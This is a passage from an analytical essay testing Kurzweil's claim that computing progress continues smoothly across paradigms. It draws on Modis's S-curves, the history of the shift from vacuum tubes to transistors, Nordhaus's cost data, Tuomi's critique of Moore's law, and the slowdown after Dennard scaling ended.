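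A more general form of the complexity brake has better evidence behind it. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, point to the economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, maintaining the same rate of progress takes twice as much research effort every 13 years. An industry can manage this for a long time by hiring, provided there are enough people to hire. Kurzweil accepts that unenhanced humans will eventually be unable to keep up, and expects machine intelligence to take over. For progress to keep its pace, machines would then have to become good researchers before human researchers run short, and we can't forecast when they will just by assuming that the trend continues.

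### Modis on one larger S-curve

Modis, who runs a forecasting firm, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that the small S-curves "are bound by envelope S-curves, which themselves saturate with time". His evidence included a slowdown in American economic growth, the approaching end of Moore's law and the levelling off in the number of internet users.

In a reply printed with the chapter, Kurzweil said that most of these examples had nothing to do with his thesis. Economic output, he argued, isn't an information technology. The number of internet users was bound to saturate because the number of people is limited, and the relevant measure would be bits transmitted, or bits per dollar. He called the point about larger S-curves irrelevant, since computing had already passed through several paradigms and still followed a smooth exponential. But the lower part of a larger S-curve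 would also look like a smooth exponential. His better answer is that physics leaves a great deal of room for improvement. There he accepts Modis's larger S-curve but puts its ceiling much further away.

Modis and Kurzweil differ enormously about how far away the ceiling is. Modis allowed for only about one more order of magnitude of growth once the curve starts to depart visibly from an exponential. This is correct for a logistic curve, which is 10% below its exponential at a tenth of the ceiling. But that is the growth remaining now only if the curve has already reached that point, which Kurzweil denies.

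Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, tries to locate the peak with a list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. He treats all of them as equally important and defines importance as added complexity multiplied by the time until the next milestone. The complexity added by milestone *i* is therefore

ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where I is the shared importance and ΔTᵢ is the gap before the next milestone. Shorter gaps mean more complexity. He fits these values to a bell-shaped curve, the rate of growth of a logistic curve, with the milestone's number in place of the date. The fitted peak comes at 13.7, between the internet and AI, and he expects the next cluster of milestones around 2050 to add less complexity than AI.

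The fit is close, with an R² of 0.98, but it depends on very little data. The first eight values are all less than 4% of the largest, so the last five gaps, of 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, largely determine the result. The last gap runs from 1995, Modis's date for the internet and genome sequencing, to 2023, his date for AI, big data and social media. If Modis had dated AI to 2012, when a neural network's success at image recognition convinced many researchers that the approach worked, the gap would be 17 years and progress would appear to be accelerating again.

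Modis's dates have also changed considerably between papers. His 2012 list dates the emergence of *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000. His 2026 list reverses the order, dating fire to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000. These early dates hardly affect the peak, but the changes show that Lanier's objection to milestone graphs applies to Modis as much as to Kurzweil. Modis himself calls the approach a heuristic indicator rather than a precise measure.

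Modis suggests that the larger S-curve might be limited by the supply of new innovators. The yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, and his complexity curve follows it about 23 to 25 years later, roughly the time a newborn takes to grow up and start contributing. He doesn't present this as proof of causation, but a shrinking supply is a more definite reason to expect a slowdown than the shape of a fitted curve.

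### The view of history behind the argument

Mark Fisher and John Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, think that Kurzweil and Modis both try to describe all of human progress with a single curve, despite their long dispute about which curve it is. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stabilise at around 72%, but about 92% of Americans now use the internet. Fisher and Severini think a logistic curve suits something with a built-in maximum, such as a percentage of a population, but that applying one to history as a whole assumes what the curve is supposed to explain.

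They are more concerned about Kurzweil's idea that history has a direction. His law began as an observation about computer hardware, but his 2005 book extends it to the whole history of the universe, tracing increasing order from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to life, brains and technology. He forecasts the Singularity, the merger of human and artificial intelligence, for the mid-2040s, and elsewhere calls it our "destiny". This view of history makes it natural to say that a successor will "invariably" appear, but without it, four past successes make another one likely at best.

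Fisher and Severini contrast this with a more cautious position that they attribute to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued in 2009 that a radical transformation of humanity requires current technological trends to continue and superintelligence to be feasible, and he thought both were likely but not guaranteed. The argument from one paradigm to the next works just as well as a claim about likelihood. The probability that a new paradigm takes over then depends on the state of the available substitutes, and a long delay or an outright failure would count against the argument.

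The belief that technological progress as a whole follows a law of acceleration is much older than computing. Fisher and Severini recount that the American historian Henry Adams proposed such a law in 1904, after extrapolating from the growth of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams estimated that coal output doubled about every ten years. At that rate it would have grown more than 5,000-fold between 1900 and 2025, but it grew roughly tenfold.

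## How vacuum tubes shrank and gave way to transistors

Kurzweil's favourite example of one paradigm replacing another is the vacuum tube, which served as the switch in the first electronic computers. In the *Information Technology Symposium*, he said that engineers shrank tubes until they couldn't make them any smaller, and "at that point, transistors came along". In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he added that engineers couldn't make tubes any smaller "and keep the vacuum", and that people expected this to end the exponential growth of computing. In a talk on the website Edge, he also said that transistors were already in use in radios and other niches, "waiting in the wings".

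Taken together, these versions make five claims:

- Tubes became smaller.
- Smaller tubes made computers more cost-effective.
- The need for a vacuum stopped tubes from shrinking further.
- People thought that progress in computing would then end.
- The transistor was already available.

### How a tube works and what shrinking changes

A vacuum tube controls a stream of electrons crossing an empty space. A heater makes one electrode, the cathode, so hot that it glows and releases electrons. A positive voltage on another electrode, the anode, attracts them. Between the two is a wire mesh called the grid. A small negative voltage on the grid holds the electrons back and can stop the current completely, so the tube can act as a fast switch with no moving parts. If the tube contained air, the electrons would collide with gas molecules and the air would soon ruin the hot cathode. Manufacturers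 therefore pumped the air out, sealed the tube and left a little reactive metal inside to absorb stray gas.

The physicists Clement Child and Irving Langmuir worked out in the 1910s how much current a tube can carry. For flat electrodes of area A, a distance d apart, with a voltage V between them, the largest current is

I = constant × A·V^(3/2) / d²

Halving every dimension reduces both A and d² to a quarter, so the current stays the same. The electrons have half as far to travel, and the electrodes need only half as much charge to change their voltage, so the smaller tube can switch faster. But each square millimetre of cathode must supply four times the current, and the anode must get rid of the same heat through a quarter of the surface. Lowering the voltage eases both problems, but the cathode still needs a heater. Shrinking alone doesn't reduce the heater power needed per unit of current,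 because a cathode's emission and its heat loss are both proportional to its area.

A smaller tube loses its vacuum faster, but it can also tolerate more gas. Gas slowly escapes from a tube's inner walls. When every dimension halves, the walls shrink to a quarter of their area and the volume to an eighth, so the pressure rises twice as fast. But an electron that crosses half the distance is half as likely to hit a molecule at a given pressure, so the tube can tolerate twice the pressure, and the two effects cancel. Other effects make small tubes harder to build: stray gas can poison a cathode of any size, and a leak through a seal fills a small tube sooner. Kurzweil's explanation is therefore plausible, but it needs evidence that real tubes reached this limit.

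### From octal tubes to the nuvistor

Tubes certainly shrank. The table gives approximate sizes, treating each tube as a cylinder.

| Type | In use from | Length × width | Volume | Typical early use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octal (eight-pin base), such as the 6SN7 | late 1930s | 8 × 3 cm | 57 cm³ | Radios |
| Seven-pin miniature | about 1940 | 5.4 × 1.9 cm | 15 cm³ | Portable radios |
| Subminiature | about 1940 | 3.8 × 1 cm | 3 cm³ | Hearing aids |
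| Nuvistor | 1959 | 2.1 × 1.1 cm | 2 cm³ | Television tuners |

Most of this shrinking happened very early. During the Second World War, American factories made millions of subminiature tubes for proximity fuzes, small radio devices in the noses of shells that detonated them near their targets. The tubes had to withstand about 20,000 times the acceleration of gravity when the shells were fired. Almost two decades later, the nuvistor was only about a third smaller by volume than these tubes.

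The designers of large computers didn't use the smallest tubes they could get. ENIAC, which a team at the University of Pennsylvania completed in 1945, had about 18,000 tubes. Many were octal types like the 6SN7, although subminiature tubes with about a twentieth of the volume were already in mass production. ENIAC's designers wanted ordinary radio tubes that they could buy cheaply and in quantity.

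IBM's 604 calculator of 1948 was the company's first machine with miniature tubes, and according to IBM's own history, stacking them more densely gave it more power in a smaller space. Columbia University's *The IBM 604 Electronic Calculating Punch* lists 1,100 tubes and 125 relays in a cabinet measuring 53 by 33 inches. Much of the gain came from packaging. Engineers had usually mounted tubes on top of a metal chassis and wired the other parts underneath, as Ken Shirriff explains in *Powering up a module from the IBM 604* (2026). In the 604, each tube and its related parts formed a module that technicians could test separately and replace in seconds. Ralph Palmer, who led the design, also set up a laboratory to improve the tubes.

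### Where the gains in tube computers came from

Smaller tubes made computers more compact and somewhat faster, but the largest gains came from using fewer tubes. ENIAC needed thousands of tubes just to store 20 ten-digit numbers. Its successors stored numbers as sound pulses in mercury, then as spots of charge on a cathode-ray screen, and finally in tiny magnetic rings called cores.

The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), for which ENIAC was built, measured this progress in a survey of American computers. In BRL's *Analysis and Trends* (1961), the score for a memory is

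log₁₀(capacity in bits / access time in seconds)

so each extra point means a tenfold improvement. Tube memory of ENIAC's kind scored up to 6.3, mercury 8.6 to 9.6, cathode-ray screens up to 10.79 and magnetic cores over 12. The step from 6.3 to 12 is an improvement of about 500,000 times, which computer designers achieved within about 15 years. The score takes no account of cost, so it exaggerates the gain per dollar, but shrinking a tube from 57 to 15 cubic centimetres can't explain an improvement anywhere near this size.

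Crystal diodes were also replacing tubes in some logic circuits. A crystal diode is a semiconductor device that needs no heater and lets current pass in only one direction, which is enough for many simple logical operations. The IBM 705 had 5,600 tubes and 11,549 diodes, according to Radiomuseum's *1955 computer survey in US*. BRL's *IBM 709* (1961) lists 2,000 tubes and 14,500 diodes in the arithmetic unit of the later IBM 709. So even a "vacuum-tube computer" of the late 1950s did much of its logic with semiconductors and stored its data in magnetic cores, while tubes supplied the amplification and power that diodes and cores couldn't.

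### Heat, failures and assembly

The serious problems of tube computers, such as power consumption, had more to do with the number of tubes than with their size. The power figures below are for whole machines, including memory, power supplies and other equipment, rather than for single tubes. Some are in kilovolt-amperes (kVA), a measure of electrical supply that slightly or moderately overstates the real power.

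| Machine | Tubes | Power | Per tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1945 | 18,000 | 150 kW | 8 W |
| IBM 604, 1948 | 1,100 | 7.59 kVA | 7 VA |
| IBM 705, mid-1950s | 5,600 | 87 kVA | 16 VA |
| SAGE centre, 1958 | 49,000 | up to 3,000 kW | 61 W |

SAGE was the American air-defence network, and each of its centres had two large computers, one of them on standby. Its power figure also includes cooling and radar displays, so it isn't closely comparable with the others. Still, there is no sign in the table that power per tube fell as tubes shrank.

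Nearly all of this power became heat, and removing the heat took more power. At the Navy's China Lake test station, the IBM 709 drew 70 kilowatts and its air conditioning 87, according to BRL. In ENIAC, the tubes' heaters alone used much of the power. A 6SN7, which contains two triodes (the basic three-electrode tube), uses about 3.8 watts to heat its cathodes. If all 18,000 tubes had used that much, the heaters would have taken 68 kilowatts. A common nuvistor of the 1960s still needed 0.85 watts for a single triode, so heater power per triode had fallen by only a little more than half in 20 years.

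Failures also became more frequent as the number of tubes grew. If tubes fail independently after an average of L hours, a machine with n tubes will lose one every L/n hours. Before ENIAC worked, many engineers thought this would make such a large machine useless. Its designers ran the tubes well below their rated voltages and left the heaters on, since tubes often failed when switched on or off. ENIAC eventually lost a tube about every two days, or one per 860,000 tube-hours. At the same rate, a SAGE centre would lose a tube every 18 hours, and a machine with a million tubes would lose one every 52 minutes.

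Tube makers could improve reliability. Engineers at MIT found that silicon in the cathode metal was forming a resistive layer in tubes that stayed switched off for long periods, as tubes in a computer often do, and manufacturers largely fixed the problem by using purer metal. SAGE's engineers also lowered the voltages during tests to find weak tubes before they failed. But a computer with a hundred times as many tubes would have needed each tube to be a hundred times more reliable just to fail equally often.

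Assembly was a similar problem. Workers put each tube together largely by hand, and others then wired the tubes into circuits. Making a tube smaller did little to reduce this labour and could make it harder, because the spacing between the grid and the cathode had to be more exact.

Researchers looking back on the change generally give such reasons. *Vacuum nanoelectronics* (Han, Oh and Meyyappan, 2012) attributes the transistor's success to ease of fabrication, cost, power consumption, weight, lifetime and suitability for integrated circuits. *Nanoscale vacuum channel transistor* (Han and Meyyappan, 2014) cites the tubes' poor reliability and high power consumption. Han and his colleagues are device engineers rather than historians, and they have an interest in presenting vacuum as a good medium for electrons. The savings in heat and power mattered from the start, but cheap fabrication and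 suitability for integrated circuits can't have mattered much when the first transistor computers appeared, because early transistors, like tubes, were separate parts that workers assembled by hand.

### RCA's case for smaller tubes

The nuvistor is the best test of the claim that engineers couldn't shrink tubes and keep the vacuum. Its shell was metal and ceramic instead of glass, and it was too small for the usual fitting through which manufacturers pumped out the air. This made the vacuum harder to create, but RCA solved the problem by assembling the tube inside a vacuum chamber.

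RCA (1959) said that the nuvistor design confirmed that the electron tube had "not yet approached its theoretical limitations". Its engineers foresaw still smaller tubes that would use one-twentieth as much power as conventional ones and last tens or even hundreds of thousands of hours. In demonstrations, nuvistors kept working while RCA's staff moved them between a furnace at 660°F and liquid nitrogen, and while a guillotine-like device struck them repeatedly. RCA expected nuvistors to find wide use in computer logic circuits.

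RCA was selling tubes, and Electronics World's *Tiny Vacuum Tube Rivals Transistor* (1959) noted that life tests weren't yet complete. RCA had already shipped its first all-transistor computer, the 501, in 1958. Nuvistors went into television sets, microphones and oscilloscopes, and RCA used them in its television tuners until 1971, but they never became important in computing. RCA's promises are therefore weak evidence that tubes could have kept up with transistors, but better evidence against the claim that tube makers had reached a limit, since they had just produced a smaller tube that held its vacuum and thought they could go further.

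The nuvistor also makes it hard to believe that people expected progress to end with the tube. Kurzweil names nobody who did. By 1959 several companies were selling transistor computers, and the trade press was asking whether tubes could still compete.

### Vacuum transistors at the scale of nanometres

Fifty years later, Han and colleagues at NASA and a Korean laboratory built electronic switches with an empty gap of 150 nanometres, far smaller than anything in a nuvistor. They made the gap by cutting a thin silicon line in two with standard chip-making methods. When they applied a voltage, electrons crossed from one silicon tip to the other.

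At this scale, neither the heater nor the vacuum is necessary. Because the gap is so narrow, a few volts produce an electric field strong enough to pull electrons out of a cold tip. The gap is also shorter than the average distance an electron travels in air before it hits a molecule, so most electrons get across even at atmospheric pressure. The device worked at less than 10 volts and carried a million times as much current when on as when off.

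Physics Today's *NASA's high-speed transistor uses same principle as vacuum tubes* gives 0.46 terahertz as the prototype's switching speed, but Han and colleagues calculated that figure from the device's measured response to voltage and an estimated capacitance, which was too small for their instrument to measure. They argue that vacuum is a better medium than silicon because electrons can in theory reach the speed of light in it. At 10 volts, an electron reaches less than 1% of the speed of light, though this is still almost four times the maximum they give for semiconductors.

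Vacuum channel transistors have not become practical rivals to ordinary chips. In the 2012 experiments, sharp tips ruptured after a single measurement, so the team had to round them. *Vacuum channel transistor combines best of semiconductors and vacuum tubes* (2017) reports that a later version worked at up to 200°C and withstood radiation, but its developers still planned to study how it ages. Tech Briefs recommends a moderate vacuum to make the devices robust.

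These experiments show that no law of physics prevents a vacuum switch from being thousands of times smaller than those of the 1950s, but not that tube makers of the time could have built one. The NASA device depends on methods that the chip industry spent half a century developing for silicon transistors, and nobody had them in 1959. With the tools available then, the practical limit on tube size may have been quite close to the size of the nuvistor, even though the physical limit was far smaller.

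### The handover from tubes to transistors

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, demonstrated the first transistor in December 1947. A transistor does the same job as a vacuum tube but is made from a solid piece of semiconductor, so it needs no heater or vacuum. AT&T wanted to replace the enormous numbers of tubes that amplified its calls and relays that connected them. It paid for the early work from its telephone business, and by the mid-1950s the armed forces were funding about half of Bell's transistor development because they needed light, rugged electronics.

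Hearing aids were the first consumer products to use transistors, starting at the end of 1952. Their subminiature tubes were the smallest in use and already small enough to wear, but transistors replaced them within a few years, mainly because transistors used less power. The tubes needed bulky batteries that users had to keep replacing, and transistors could run on much smaller ones.

Early transistor computers weren't obviously better than tube machines. The University of Manchester had an experimental one working in November 1953, with 92 transistors and 550 diodes, though it still used a few tubes to generate its clock signal. The full-size version of 1955 used only 150 watts but averaged an hour and a half between errors. CADET, which the British atomic research centre at Harwell first ran in February 1955, was fully transistorised but ran at only 58 kilohertz, slower than ENIAC's 100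 kilohertz ten years before.

IBM demonstrated an experimental transistor version of its 604 in October 1954 but didn't sell it. The 608, which followed in December 1957, used 90% less power than comparable tube models and took up half the space, yet IBM delivered only a few dozen. IBM's managers had been free to choose between tubes and transistors, and many had kept choosing tubes. Shortly before the first 608 shipped, the company's head, Thomas Watson Jr., ordered them to set a date after which IBM would release no new tube products.

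The clearest comparison is between two large scientific computers that could run largely the same programs. IBM first installed the tube-based 709 in August 1958 and delivered the transistorised 7090 about 15 months later. These are the average times that IBM's *7090 Data Processing System* (1959) gives for each operation, in millionths of a second:

| Operation | 709 (tubes) | 7090 (transistors) | Speed-up |
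|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24 | 4.8 | 5.0 times |
| Multiplication | 190 | 27.8 | 6.8 times |
| Division | 240 | 33.6 | 7.1 times |
| Floating-point addition | 84 | 14.6 | 5.8 times |
| Floating-point multiplication | 170 | 26.5 | 6.4 times |

IBM also said that transistors cut power and air-conditioning needs by as much as 70% and that the new machine's compact cabinets saved up to half the floor space.

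Some of the extra speed came from improvements to memory rather than from replacing tubes. Both machines used magnetic-core memory, which took 12 millionths of a second per cycle in the 709 and 2.4 in the 7090. An addition took two memory cycles on each machine, so addition and memory both became five times faster. Transistors helped drive that memory, but IBM had also improved the memory itself. Multiplication and division sped up by more than the memory did, which is a better sign of faster logic circuits.

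Sources disagree about the prices. Two entries in a computer history wiki, *IBM 709* and *IBM 7090*, list starting prices of $2.6 million and $2.9 million, a 12% increase, but *IBM 7090* also says that the newer machine cost a third more. Other sources say that the 7090 rented for half as much as the 709. Even if the 7090 cost a third more, it was six times as fast, so it gave four and a half times as much computing per dollar.

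IBM stopped selling the 709 in April 1960. By then, companies had been building tube and transistor computers side by side for more than six years, counting from the Manchester prototype. Some machines contained both. A US Office of Naval Research newsletter describes a "transitional machine" with about 8,000 tubes and transistors, in which tubes did most of the arithmetic and control while the memory used both. SAGE's tube computers remained in service until the early 1980s.

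### Exhaustion or displacement

Some evidence suggests that tube computing was approaching its limits. The smallest tubes had hardly shrunk since about 1940, and every tube still needed a heater. IBM's 704 of the mid-1950s and its replacement, the 709, took the same time to add two numbers, although memory speed also limited how fast they could do this. Above all, heat and failures made it increasingly impractical to add more tubes to a machine. By the time of SAGE, a single centre needed megawatts of power and a complete spare computer.

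But tubes were still becoming more reliable and using less power when transistors displaced them, and tube designers expected further progress. Transistors won because they were already better for computers by 1959 and were improving much faster. Kurzweil is right that tubes shrank and that the transistor was available before computer makers needed it, but he is wrong to treat the vacuum as the decisive limit. He also overstates how much computing gained from smaller tubes.

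This matters for his premise that people search harder for a substitute as the old paradigm nears its ceiling. In 1945, before ENIAC was finished, Bell set up the research group that went on to invent the transistor, so a slowdown in tube computers can't have prompted the search. Computing got a successor to the tube in time partly because Bell, a telephone company, had needed one sooner. Pressure from computer makers and the armed forces did speed up the transistor's development, but only after it had been invented.

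Transistors didn't remove every limit that tube machines had faced. Engineers still had to connect thousands of separate parts, and each joint was another place for a fault. In the late 1950s Jack Morton, a vice-president at Bell, called this the "tyranny of numbers". The problem lasted until integrated circuits let manufacturers make many transistors and their connections together on one piece of silicon.

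## Whether computing kept one trend through five paradigms

Kurzweil's main evidence that a trend can continue from one paradigm to the next is his chart of how much computing speed $1,000 would buy with each of 49 machines. The machines span five paradigms, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and Moore's law covers only the last. Kurzweil wrote beside the chart that "each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace."

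### The curve through the 49 machines

The chart doesn't show an exponential trend in the strict sense, because the line curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale. He put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and he fitted this formula to it:

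calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This gives a hundred-thousandth of a calculation per second in 1900, about one in 1950 and 2.5 billion in 2000.

Kurzweil explains the curve with a small model. He assumes that computing power per dollar is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows in proportion to the amount of computing people do. With constant spending, dW/dt = cW, which is an ordinary exponential. If spending N grows exponentially, then

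dW/dt = c·N·W

The growth rate, cN, now rises in step with spending, and W grows as a double exponential. (Kurzweil's printed solution has the square of time in the exponent, which isn't a double exponential, but the correct solution of his equation is.)

In the fitted formula, the growth rate in 2000 is 3.4 times the rate in 1900, so spending on computing should have risen only 3.4-fold over the century, but it rose far more. The economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimates in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* that manufacturers made 6,700 calculating machines in the 1890s and 780,000 in the 1910s, an increase of more than a hundredfold before anyone had built an electronic computer. Extra spending must have produced much less extra progress than it does in the model.

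### When people used each paradigm

Kurzweil dates the transistor to around 1947 and the integrated circuit to around 1958. These are the years of their invention, and computers came later. Nordhaus lists the years of the machines in his own data:

| Paradigm | Kurzweil's date or example | Machines in Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical | The 1890 US census | 1902–1950 |
| Relays | Wartime codebreaking | 1939–1944 |
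| Vacuum tubes | The forecast of Eisenhower's election in 1952 | 1942–1961 |
| Separate transistors | Around 1947 | 1956–1979 |
| Integrated circuits | Around 1958 | From 1971 (microprocessors) |

Nordhaus's last category starts late because it covers only microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip. Manufacturers were already building computers from simpler integrated circuits in the 1960s.

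The overlaps are a problem for the idea that each paradigm took over when the last one reached its limits. The relay machines in Nordhaus's data span only five years, and the first tube machines appeared three years into that period. Relays can hardly have reached their limits by then, but they were much slower than tubes. Electromechanical calculators also outlasted the relay computers that supposedly replaced them.

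Kurzweil's example of a relay computer is also wrong. He credits "Turing's relay-based 'Robinson' machine" with cracking the German Enigma code, but the Robinson machines were used against a different German cipher, Lorenz, and contained tubes as well as relays. Turing's machine for Enigma was the bombe.

### A break in the 1940s

Nordhaus collected data on 253 devices, about five times as many as Kurzweil. He set the speed of a person working by hand at 1, based on someone who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He measured early machines mostly by how fast they added, and later ones by more varied tests, ending with a suite of programs that includes chess, image recognition and weather modelling. He then estimated the cost per unit of computing, including the cost of running the machine.

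The table gives his growth rates as doubling times for the amount of computing a dollar buys. He compares the median machine of each period with the median of the next. The last column gives the doubling time from Kurzweil's formula at about the same date.

| Periods compared | Fall in cost per year (logarithmic rate) | Doubling time, Nordhaus | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
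| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 1.1% | 63 years | 3.9 years |
| 1900–39 to 1940s | 5.3% | 13 years | 2.8 years |
| 1940s to 1950s | 38.9% | 1.8 years | 2.2 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 42.7% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 31.1% | 2.2 years | 1.7 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 28.8% | 2.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 74.2% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 60.6% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

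The two columns agree fairly well from the 1940s onwards, although Nordhaus finds a slowdown in the 1970s and a second acceleration from about 1985, whereas Kurzweil shows a smooth curve. They don't agree at all before the 1940s. Nordhaus estimates that computing improved by around 3% a year then, probably no faster than the economy as a whole. His statistical test dates the break in the trend to 1944, though it can't rule out neighbouring years.

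Growth of 3% a year from 1900 to 1939 produces a threefold improvement, while Kurzweil's formula gives about 4,700-fold. Nordhaus (2001) put the gain for the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold in an earlier draft, *The Progress of Computing*. He warns that his figures from before 1945 may contain large errors and that estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three, but errors of that size are too small to explain the difference from Kurzweil's figure.

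One of Nordhaus's examples suggests that Kurzweil's curve starts much too low. In 1909 the Burroughs company reported that a clerk with its adding machine could add a column equivalent to about 50 numbers in a minute and a half. If the machine cost the equivalent of $10,000 today, that is about 0.06 additions per second for $1,000. Kurzweil's formula gives 0.00005 for the same year. His calculations include harder operations than addition, but that would hardly account for a factor of a thousand. His choice of machines may explain part of the gap. The list he published with the chart in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* begins with Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, which it dates to 1900, although Babbage designed it in the 1830s and nobody has ever built it.

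Kurzweil had told Lanier that adding more machines to his graphs only made the trends clearer, but Nordhaus added about 200 and found a break. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson, who has extended Kurzweil's chart several times, claims that depressions and world wars made no meaningful difference to the trend (Jurvetson (2009), in *Transcending Moore's Law*). In Nordhaus's figures, however, the largest change came in the middle of the Second World War, when governments were paying for electronic machines to break codes and calculate the paths of shells.

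Some independent research supports a continuous trend. In 2006 Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee of MIT assembled more than a century of data on how well people could store, transmit and process information. They found generally continuous progress in all three, whichever technology was dominant. In *Progress towards a "more useful theory" of Engineering Innovation*, Magee (2008) adds that Moore's 1965 prediction extended the previous 50 years of progress in computing, which Magee puts at seven orders of magnitude. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of computing fell by less than four orders of magnitude between the late nineteenth century and the 1960s. Magee's total is close to Kurzweil's, so it has the same problem with early machines like the Burroughs.

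The disagreement matters because two of Kurzweil's four paradigm changes, to relays and then to tubes, happened within a few years of each other around the time of the break. If Nordhaus is right, they started an exponential trend rather than continuing an existing one. In recent talks Kurzweil begins in 1939, when by his figures a dollar bought 0.0000007 calculations per second, and ends with a Google computer at 130 billion per dollar. That is an average of one doubling every year and a half, and it leaves out the period that Nordhaus disputes.

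Later changes in the growth rate don't coincide with changes of paradigm either. The move from tubes to transistors barely shows in Nordhaus's figures. The slowdown of the 1970s came just as microprocessors arrived, and the acceleration of the 1980s came in the middle of the integrated-circuit paradigm. These changes partly depend on the measure used. Between the 1970s and the 1980s the median computer became only twice as powerful, because people started buying small personal computers, but the cost of a given amount of computing fell more than twelvefold.

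### Tuomi on Moore's law

Ilkka Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that even the fifth paradigm never followed the regular trend that people attribute to it. He notes that the law kept changing. In 1965 Moore said that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component doubled every year. In 1975 he switched to the most complex chip and a doubling every two years. Other people later changed the period to 18 months, a figure Moore denies giving, and applied the law to processing power and then to the price of computing. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

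Tuomi also found that Moore's check on his first prediction was generous. Moore had predicted 65,000 components on a chip by 1975. As proof he offered a memory device with 16,384 bits, which Intel soon withdrew from production. He plotted it at about 32,000 components but treated it as having 64,000 in his calculations.

Chips are also hard to date, because a type of chip usually sells for about ten years and its price changes enormously in that time. Chips that held 16 kilobits of memory went on sale in 1976, but a date based on sales volume would be about 1983. If the number of components doubles every two years, the choice between those dates changes the apparent result by a factor of 11. Most graphs of Moore's law don't show which kind of date was used, so the people who make them have some freedom to move points towards the line.

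For his own test, Tuomi plotted the number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors. The number doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386, and every 54 months in the Pentium families of the 1990s. But over the whole period, from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000, it doubled on average every two years and half a month, almost exactly the rate in Moore's revised prediction. The number caught up with that rate at the end of the 1990s, largely because Intel put memory on the same chip as the processor.

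Kurzweil replied in 2003 that Tuomi was disputing the length of the doubling time, and that Tuomi's figures still showed exponential growth. They do show it for the total, but a trend whose doubling time varies between 22 and 54 months is a poor guide to the next five years. Tuomi's test is also weak evidence about Kurzweil's chart, because it counts transistors rather than computing per dollar. Nordhaus found some of the fastest growth in price-performance during the years when Tuomi found the slowest growth in transistors.

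An S-curve would have given forecasters much worse predictions than Moore's line did. Magee fitted a logistic S-curve to Moore's original data and got a ceiling below 10,000 components per chip. By 2008, chips had about a billion.

### Slower clocks and dearer transistors

Until the mid-2000s, chip makers got faster and more efficient transistors just by making them smaller. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A transistor's power consumption is proportional to CV²f, where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f the number of times it switches per second. If engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by k, then C falls by a factor of k, V² falls by a factor of k², and f can rise by a factor of k. Each transistor therefore uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many fit into the same area, a chip of the same size gives off no more heat than before.

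This rule, known as Dennard scaling, stopped working around 2005. At very low voltages a transistor never switches off completely and leaks current, which wastes power, so engineers could no longer reduce the voltage much. With V fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, and a chip with k² times as many produces k² times as much heat, so manufacturers had to hold the clock speed down. Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, and its fastest desktop processor of 2024 reached 6.2. If clock speed had grown at the rate Nordhaus measured for the years up to 2006, the 2024 processor would have run at nearly 1,000 gigahertz.

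Designers could still make a processor do more in each clock cycle, so single programs kept getting faster for longer. The standard textbook *Computer Architecture* puts the growth in their speed at 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% until 2011, 12% until 2015 and 3.5% over the next few years. Growth has recovered somewhat since then but remains far below the old rate.

Transistors kept getting smaller after 2005, though more slowly. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started mass production of its "5-nanometre" generation in 2020 and its "2-nanometre" generation at the end of 2025. These names no longer refer to any particular dimension. Getting from one to the other took two steps, which by the company's own figures increased the density of a typical chip by about 30% and then 15%, or roughly 50% in all. At the industry's old pace of halving dimensions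 every six years, density would have risen about 250% in that time. Memory cells on the chip hardly shrank in the first step.

The cost per transistor has improved even less, because each new generation needs more expensive factories. A density gain of 15% lowers the cost per transistor only if the price of a silicon wafer rises by less than 15%. Trade-press reports have put the increase in wafer price for the 2-nanometre generation as high as 50%, which would make each transistor about 30% more expensive.

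Yet the largest products contain far more transistors than they used to. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor announced in 2024, has 208 billion, about 5,000 times as many as Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000. That is again one doubling every two years. Nvidia reached that number partly by making each chip several times larger and joining two together, and it charges tens of thousands of dollars for the processor.

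The B200 is a GPU, or graphics processing unit, a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once. GPUs became the leading hardware for cheap computing because many slow processors give off less heat than one very fast one. In 2016 an Nvidia Titan X did 11 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and cost $1,200. The RTX 4090 of late 2022 did 83 trillion for $1,600. After inflation, operations per dollar doubled every 2.2 years between the two. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a doubling time of about 2.5 years for GPUs between 2006 and 2021, while AI Impacts found 3.7 years in data up to early 2017. The RTX 5090, released in January 2025, did 105 trillion operations per second at a list price of $1,999. After inflation, that was only about 8% more 32-bit operations per dollar than the RTX 4090, and shops often charged well above the list price.

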